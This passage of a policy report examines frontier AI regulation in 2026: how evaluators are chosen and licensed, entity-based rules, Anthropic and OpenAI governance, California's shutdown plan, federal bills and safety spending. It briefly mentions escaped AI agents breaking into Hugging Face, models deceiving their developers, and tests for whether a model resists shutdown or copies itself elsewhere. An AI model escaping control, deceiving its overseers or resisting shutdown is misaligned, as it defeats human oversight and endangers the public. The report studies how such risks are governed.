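| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks, by methods the state has reviewed | None, but the audit is evidence |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | None in the audit provisions |
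| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above the revenue and spending thresholds | Compliance and, for the largest, adequacy | None |

### Who picks and pays the evaluator

All four measures let a developer choose its own evaluator, and none creates a public fund to pay for the work. California and Illinois forbid payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same ban for its compliance auditors but leaves most payment rules for licensed evaluators to later regulations. Such a ban leaves the main conflict of interest in place, because an evaluator with a fixed fee of $10 million a year could still lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report.

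The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator and 473 plants for two years and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

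Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly at the worst polluters.

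The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. It is still strong evidence that honest reporting depends on how auditors are assigned and paid. The repeat measurements would be the hardest to copy for AI. A technician can measure the dust from a chimney again, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

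Credit rating agencies show what can happen without such changes. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage-backed bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and a nationwide fall in house prices explain some of these downgrades.

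More competition may have made credit ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied company bonds as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two largest. Ratings from those two agencies rose and became less useful for predicting defaults. This is a serious problem for a regulatory market, which relies on competition among evaluators to improve methods. Evaluators will compete on quality only if developers gain nothing by choosing a lenient one.

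A government could remove most of that gain by assigning evaluators itself. If five developers each needed a $10 million evaluation, the government could collect $12 million from each, spend $50 million on the evaluations and use the other $10 million to have different evaluators repeat a fifth of the tests. Developers could object to an evaluator only over a conflict of interest. However, evaluators would have less reason to invent cheaper methods, because these would no longer win them clients. The government could restore some of that incentive by giving more work to evaluators whose findings other teams had confirmed.

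Congress considered a similar system for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. A Senate amendment would have had a public board assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law only required a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan. Legislators who want evaluators assigned to AI developers would find it easier to require this before developers and evaluators have signed long contracts.

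### Access and reports

An evaluator's conclusions can't be much better than the information it receives. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for what an audit can establish. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, it examines the whole company and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth level, it could rule out serious deception by the developer.

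The first level is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon. Auditors would then need to see more private information, rely less on company statements and look more broadly at how the company manages risk. The third and fourth levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from demand for audits, which makes their admission about the upper levels more credible.

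The difference between levels matters in practice. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the losses of control it admitted to the state. An auditor who relied on the public count could have reached a much more favorable conclusion than one who searched the company's logs.

Illinois gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises and can forbid notes or copies. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding later. The FRONTIER Act has stronger access rules. It gives licensed evaluators access to records, staff and systems, allows only narrow security restrictions, and requires evaluators to describe any serious limits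 on their access in their reports.

Laws also have to specify who sees the findings. AB 1405 requires an auditor to give its report to the developer but not to the state. Illinois requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the version they must send to the state is also redacted. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator sends its full report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't bargain over the findings before the government sees them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed letting evaluators publish their concerns, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review, as long as they keep confidential details secret.

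After receiving a report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the evaluator then has seven days to judge whether those fixes are enough. The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to respond. It has no equivalent penalty for responding and then leaving the problem unfixed, although later regulations might add one. Ignoring a recommendation could still be expensive, because someone injured by the same fault could use the recommendation as evidence of negligence.

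If an evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and could issue longer orders after that. Disobeying could cost $10 million a day. These powers suit a dangerous model that a developer is about to release, but they are too slow for escaped agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

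### Losing a licence

Under SB 813, California's agency must write procedures for removing an evaluator, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity. AB 1405 makes any violation of its rules a ground for removing an auditor from the register, after the auditor has had a chance to correct the problem. Both laws concentrate on how evaluators behave, so an honest and well-organised evaluator might keep its place even if its methods missed every important danger.

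Under the FRONTIER Act, the government must revoke an evaluator's licence if the evaluator breaks its approved plan, loses its independence or uses methods that technology has made obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if a model the evaluator verified turns out to have inadequate precautions, unless the evaluator had identified the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. This exception gives evaluators a good reason to report problems. It might also lead them to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to find. Requiring evaluators to rank their findings by expected harm would help.

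The threat of revoking an evaluator's license becomes less believable as the number of evaluators falls. If two evaluators serve five developers, closing one leaves the other with more work than it can do and no competitor. Regulators could instead fine a careless evaluator, bar the individuals responsible, or stop it from taking new clients while it finishes its current work.

Loss of the licence would be the main sanction, because evaluators would be almost impossible to sue. The FRONTIER Act protects a licensed evaluator from claims over any catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost $30 million because an evaluator skipped a test could not sue the evaluator.

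Evaluators probably need some protection from liability. An evaluator with $20 million in assets couldn't pay for a $50 billion accident and might refuse to examine the most dangerous models. Credit rating agencies reacted similarly in 2010, when Congress removed a rule that shielded them from certain claims by investors. They refused to let companies use their ratings in prospectuses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission quickly allowed companies to leave the ratings out. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors only if they follow established good practice. Legislators could also make evaluators liable for carelessness up to a fixed sum, such as three times the year's fee, and require them to insure that amount.

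### Capture and the shortage of staff

An evaluator can come to serve the industry it examines without being bribed. Its staff may hope to work for a developer later, or it may sell the developer other services. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after its accounts proved false.

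California's rules address part of this. Under AB 1405, auditors can't examine their own work, seek a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone who held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that restriction, so an auditor can discuss a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions.

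The body that licenses evaluators can be captured too. Developers know more than officials about what an evaluator should test, and SB 813 requires engineers from competing AI companies to join the working groups that advise on standards. Excluding them would waste much of the available expertise. Safety experts must also take part, and publishing the groups' disagreements would make it easier to see whose advice the agency followed. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can bar them from auditing public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the government approving its standards. The FRONTIER Act keeps supervision inside the Commerce Department but has Congress's auditors report each year on whether evaluators are independent and whether there are enough of them.

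There may not be enough qualified people to fill these jobs. Anthropic's arrangement with METR uses six people. If five developers each needed a team of that size, and other teams repeated a fifth of their work, the country would need about 36 full-time evaluators. Even that many may be hard to hire, because they must understand frontier models, cybersecurity and biology, and the developers can usually pay them more. Extra duties, such as checking a developer's report of its safety spending, would add to their work, though ordinary accountants could do some of it.

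Brundage and colleagues propose sharing specialists among evaluators and accrediting them by level and subject, so that a biosecurity group need not also be expert in hacking. The FRONTIER Act allows such subcontracting but keeps the main evaluator responsible for the whole assessment. Under the Act, the largest developers need not hire a licensed evaluator until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. But the government can grant a licence only if it finds every part of the applicant's plan adequate to ensure acceptable precautions. If the most demanding kinds of audit aren't yet feasible, an honest official might license nobody, and the duty to hire an evaluator would never begin. A temporary licence for the best methods now available, with a fixed renewal date, would avoid that result without requiring officials to call those methods good enough.

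## Regulating the company rather than the model

Most frontier AI laws apply to developers based partly on how much computation they used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that legislators should instead base coverage on features of the company, such as its research budget. This entity-based regulation would cover all of a developer's risky conduct, whether or not it involves a particular model.

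The United States already regulates much of banking and insurance at the level of the company. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Product-by-product approval suits medicines better, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill riskier. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since a developer has to keep defending a widely used model against new attacks.

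### What a compute threshold misses

Some of the most dangerous failures at an AI developer have nothing to do with a model's properties, so rules about how developers test their models would not prevent them. A foreign spy might steal a training method that lets another government build a powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor AI agents, or managers might secretly abolish a committee that is supposed to stop dangerous releases.

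Rules that apply only after a developer releases a model also miss internal use. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the damage depended both on what an unreleased OpenAI model could do and on how OpenAI had isolated and supervised it.

Models can become more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Each might pass a safety test on its own. Or 500 agents might all run on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half of California's threshold. A test based on training compute would not cover them, however much they could do together.

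It is also hard to decide which calculations count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on its final training run, 2 × 10^25 on an earlier attempt that failed, and 2 × 10^25 on generating artificial training data. The total of 11 × 10^25 is slightly above California's threshold, but only if all three count. States could count differently, and developers could arrange their work to stay below the threshold. Automated research adds to the problem, because a model above the threshold might find a training method that needs fewer operations, which would keep its successor below the threshold.

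If a law instead applied to any model with a specified dangerous ability, developers could avoid regulation by not looking for that ability, even though the public depends on them to look for it.

### A spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The start-up in the first section sold too little to count as a large developer in California, but this wording would cover it if it spent $1.2 billion on research. The leading developers spend far more than the threshold. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi.

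This approach also simplifies reporting. If a law requires a report on each new model, regulators have to decide how much a developer can change an old model before it becomes a new one. An entity-based law could require the developer to report every three months on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or using. The developer would also report major decisions, such as starting a new kind of training, when it made them.

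Companies might evade the trigger through accounting. A developer that spends $1.2 billion could divide the work among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. This is a good answer about subsidiaries, but a developer near the threshold could also record $300 million of experiments as customer support, so legislators would need a definition of research that an accountant could check.

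The other objection is that dangerous models may become cheap to build. If dozens of companies well behind the frontier could build a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, a rule for the biggest spenders would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the biggest spenders would still create distinctive risks, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining companies. A legislature could cover some of these companies by applying the rule to any company that meets either a spending test or a compute test, but it would then have to decide which calculations count toward the compute test for companies that spend less than $1 billion.

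### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all use compute to decide which companies they cover, but many of the duties they impose concern the company's conduct. According to the California Assembly, SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. That framework must cover internal use of models and the security of unreleased model weights, so the law already deals with some of the problems Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

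The table compares the main duties of the largest developers. The EU column includes the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Under the code, send it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary if necessary |
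| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who assess or manage safety risks | None in the Act, but general state employment law applies | People who report breaches of the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

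The EU's penalty is the only one that rises with the company's revenue. A developer with $35 billion in annual revenue, about what Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026, could owe the EU about $1 billion. California would have to prove more than 1,000 violations to impose the same penalty.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines. The California State Assembly (2025) describes SB 53's reporting system as tracking severe or high-risk events. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature, so outsiders can't easily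 check what developers report.

None of the three laws requires a developer to carry insurance, spend a minimum amount on safety, or get permission before training or releasing a model. None limits how much AI research a company may hand over to its own AI systems. None requires a yearly independent audit yet, although Illinois will from 2028. The EU goes furthest towards direct control, because its officials can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is poorly suited to a model the developer has never put on the market.

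### Public benefit corporations

The laws above leave most decisions about a dangerous model to the company, so it matters who inside the company can refuse a profitable release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law requires the directors to balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct affects.

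This protects directors who choose caution. If they give up $500 million of profit to delay a dangerous model, shareholders will struggle to show that the directors breached their duty. But it does little to make directors cautious. The law treats them as having balanced the interests properly if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that at least some people of sound judgment would approve. Directors who read the test results and release the model anyway would usually meet that standard.

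Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million in shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports a $1.5 trillion valuation for Anthropic, at which 2 percent would be worth $30 billion. Listing the company would therefore let a few wealthy safety advocates buy enough shares to sue, though it wouldn't improve their chances of winning.

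### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic adds a second layer of control through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, which holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

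NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive or block a release. Suppose an evaluator warns the board on Monday that a model the managers want to release on Friday is unsafe. The directors could stop the release. If they refused, the trustees would have to learn of the warning, decide that the directors were wrong, replace enough of them, and rely on the new directors to overrule the managers, all within four days. The trust is better suited to choosing careful directors in advance than to stopping a particular release.

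The seven co-founders also hold power through a company they control, Founder LLC. It holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote that share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, the founders and other shareholders may differ (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*).

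The Class F share can protect a cautious founder from impatient investors, but it can't protect the public from founders who take too much risk. The trust is supposed to do that, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule it if Anthropic's employees, who have their own class of voting shares, support them. If that is right, the trust is weakest when founders and employees agree on a risky decision. Each founder also owns more than 240 million ordinary shares, so they gain from profitable releases, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity.

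When most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly. The trust would have fewer rivals for control, but thezvi doubts that its members know enough about AI safety to use that power well.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26 percent in the business, OpenAI Group, and kept the power to appoint and remove all of the group's directors. A committee of the foundation's board can also order extra safeguards or stop a release, which Anthropic's trust can't do directly.

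Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations, which casts doubt on Axios's claim that Anthropic's status as one matters more than OpenAI's foundation. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the Group's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance competing interests.

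The attorneys general supervise charities and can sue on the public's behalf if the foundation neglects its purpose. Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI relies instead on consumer protection and nuisance law.

The foundation's independence is less certain. When OpenAI restructured, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, so in a dispute they would largely be overruling themselves. Formal control may also give them little real power. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, but nearly all of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The board hadn't dismissed him over a particular unsafe release, but directors who tried to stop one could face the same threat.

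| Arrangement | Who could stop a profitable but unsafe release? | Who could sue if nobody did? |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | The board | Shareholders with a large enough stake, who would probably lose |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, by replacing directors | The same shareholders, and only over the directors' decision |
| Anthropic's Class F share | The founders, mainly through their jobs and their influence over the board | Shareholders, in narrow cases such as self-dealing |
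| OpenAI's foundation | The foundation's safety committee, or its board by replacing directors | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

People injured by the release could still bring an ordinary tort claim. To prevent the release, they would need to persuade one of the parties listed in the table to act or find a government with the power to block it.

### California's November recommendations

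On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a plan that would give California that power. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who proposed the licensed private regulators described in the previous section. The report is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

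Developers now write their own safety frameworks. Under the plan, the state would set minimum standards for every stage of training, development and use, Random Lengths News reports. Licensed evaluators would test whether developers met them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, notes that developers would have to prove that they comply. If they couldn't, a court could forbid further model development until they did.

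The state could order a developer to shut down a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and to lift the order when the danger had passed. Each developer would also have to prepare a shutdown plan and test it, including by checking whether the model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

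An emergency power works only if the state learns of the emergency in time. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the plan would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would also have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. If an attack lasted as long as the one on Hugging Face, and the developer noticed it immediately but took the full 48 hours to report it, the state would have about 12 hours left to act. The plan would also protect contractors and former employees who report dangers, which could bring some warnings sooner.

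Its most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Developers would report how they divide their computing power each quarter, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 megawatts of computers and uses 20 percent of them for research run by its AI agents. A 10 percent cap would cut this from 200 megawatts to 100. But if the company expanded to 3,000 megawatts, the same cap would allow 300, more than it used before the cap. A limit in fixed units would prevent this, although the state would have to adjust it as chips improved. The developer might also have an engineer approve each experiment with a click and report the work as human research. Wiblin warns that the law needs a definition of AI research that companies can't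 evade by relabeling their work.

Such a cap could be expensive for developers. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will fall behind its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. This makes a rule for all developers more useful than a promise by one, but also gives them all a reason to oppose the rule.

In early December, the recommendations had no legal force. Legislators were due to return on 7 December, and a bill they passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. They could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority, which Democrats have in both houses. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to follow through on the plan, but when he welcomed it he mentioned the standards,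 evaluators, incident reports and shutdown power and not the cap.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has given members of Congress a narrower proposal. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft based on a framework the company published in June. The framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. It combines a compute test with the kind of spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

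The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and let registered outside evaluators review their work. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists.

Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency allowed to act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

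Baker Botts notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused that much harm. But the test concerns the risk of harm, so the government wouldn't have to wait for 50 casualties. It's less clear how likely the harm must be. A judge could easily decide that the 0.3 percent yearly chance of an accident in the earlier example isn't a near-term risk, even though it's large enough to justify the $40 million safeguard. The blocking power therefore suits emergencies, and the bill would need separate standards to make developers take ordinary precautions.

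Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from officials who panic or want to punish a company for political reasons. It also takes longer than California's proposed order, which would stop the model before a court reviewed the evidence. Anthropic would benefit from limits on the government's power to stop its products, but it is still asking lawmakers to grant a power that no federal agency clearly has. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the company declined to discuss how legislators had received the draft.

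### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed making developers show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

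Developers already owe a duty of care under negligence law, but a victim usually has to wait for an injury before enforcing it. The Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions before anyone is hurt and send government auditors to test products. Negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role in blocking unsafe models. Reuters couldn't find out what would count as reasonable. The proposal's effect would depend mostly on that definition, because a developer that copied its competitors' weak precautions might call them reasonable.

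By the end of the month, the talks had stopped. Cruz said that the two sides had no agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats will control the Senate from January, so her framework may matter more than the stalled draft.

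### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can make a federal rule a minimum, which leaves stricter state rules in force, or a maximum, which removes them. Suppose federal law requires incident reports within 72 hours, while one state requires them within 48 hours and another within 15 days. A federal minimum leaves the 48-hour rule in force and makes the 15-day rule irrelevant, while a federal maximum replaces both.

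The president can't override a state law with an executive order alone. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with AI laws it considered too burdensome. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had resisted, and that by June the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

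Congress has considered several proposals to block state AI laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have applied general laws, including tort law, and regulated models after release. Under such a rule, California probably couldn't cap the computing power used for AI research, but it might still be able to shut down a released model.

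Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The Senate negotiators also discussed blocking state laws on certain risks from AI models. By contrast, Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the June draft, wanted its successor to override only weaker state laws, and in November she was revising that bill, the FRONTIER Act, to do so. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement.

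None of these proposals had become law by early December. Wiblin said that, from what he had heard in Washington, preemption was "basically off the table" for the lame-duck session. He wants California to act, but the makeup of the new Congress supports his view that preemption will be hard to pass later too. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to defeat a bill that replaces California's rules with weaker ones but well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI companies.

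Courts could still strike down state rules without any new federal law. Wiblin expects developers to argue that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, that its disclosure rules violate free speech, or that an immediate shutdown denies them a fair hearing. The argument about borders became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. The shutdown power may be easier to defend if courts can review an order within hours, but a cap on research inside a company would raise questions that no court has yet answered for AI.

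## Measuring what developers spend on safety

A law can't set a minimum for safety spending unless someone can measure it. US accounting rules make public companies disclose their total research and development expense but have no category for safety, so each developer decides what to count and whether to publish a figure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies for what they know about automated AI research. Outsiders know even less about safety spending. In early December 2026, the main evidence was one week of compute figures from Anthropic and a 2023 pledge from OpenAI.

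### Anthropic's 6 percent and 12 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research its own models perform, how well staff oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute figures come from one week, 13 to 20 July. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-driven research and development, the share was about 12 percent.

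The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. The 12 percent is a share of only the compute used for research by AI agents. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute for research, 25 of them for research by agents. Safety work would have taken 3 of those 25 units and 3 of the other 75, so its share of the compute for non-agent research would have been 4 percent. Agents can't have used more than about half of the research compute, because their safety work alone would then have exceeded 6 percent of the total.

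Some press reports misreported these figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) presents the 12 percent as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of every kind, but four other reports, including Mint's, agree that it is the safety share within AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. The base is wrong, because 6 percent of research compute would be only 3 percent of all compute if half of the computers served customers. "Safety monitoring" is also too narrow, because Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted. Alignment research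 tries to make models behave as their developers intend, and interpretability research studies how they work internally.

Anthropic calls its figures conservative. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the company left out the compute for its safety classifiers, models that check for misuse. Both choices lower the safety share. But Anthropic classified its own work, so an outsider can't tell whether it also counted some ordinary product research as safety work. The company plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measurements like these.

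One week may also be unrepresentative. If a large training run had begun on 12 July, the safety share would have fallen even if the safety teams had done the same work as the week before. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards its measurements as prototypes, and that comparing laboratories would require a common method and independent checks.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June and a public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October. Press accounts of the public version give no figure for safety spending, but they give larger totals. Besides the $16.3 billion of revenue mentioned earlier, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) lists compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing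 reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the operating loss at $693 million. The revenue and the loss imply operating costs of about $17 billion, of which compute was slightly more than half.

*Anthropic's IPO* (Daily Sabah, 2026) lists cloud services, data centre space, equipment leases and energy among Anthropic's computing costs. The total doesn't show how much went to research, let alone safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the company is playing down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". That may be right, but a company selling shares has a reason to sound cautious with money however much it spends on safety.

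The prospectus and the July percentage together give a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute. If all the compute had gone to research, 6 percent would have been about $540 million for the half-year. The estimate is about $320 million if 60 percent went to research, and about $160 million if 30 percent did. These estimates assume that the July week was typical of the previous six months and that research compute cost the same as other compute. They use Anthropic's definition of safety work and exclude its researchers' pay.

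### What outsiders can estimate about other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published no comparable figure. Outsiders can estimate these companies' total compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch does this for all four and Anthropic. Epoch estimates the compute each developer uses rather than the compute it owns, because some mostly rent their computers.

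A company's total computing power isn't enough to estimate its safety spending. Suppose a developer uses the equivalent of 1 million chips. If research uses 40 to 70 percent of them, and safety uses 3 to 10 percent of the research chips, the safety teams might have from 12,000 to 70,000 chips. The highest estimate is almost six times the lowest, even if the total is exactly right.

Estimates of the number of safety staff depend on similar judgments. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI were still there. He based his estimate on what he knew of his former colleagues and his own view of whose work counted as safety work.

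### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

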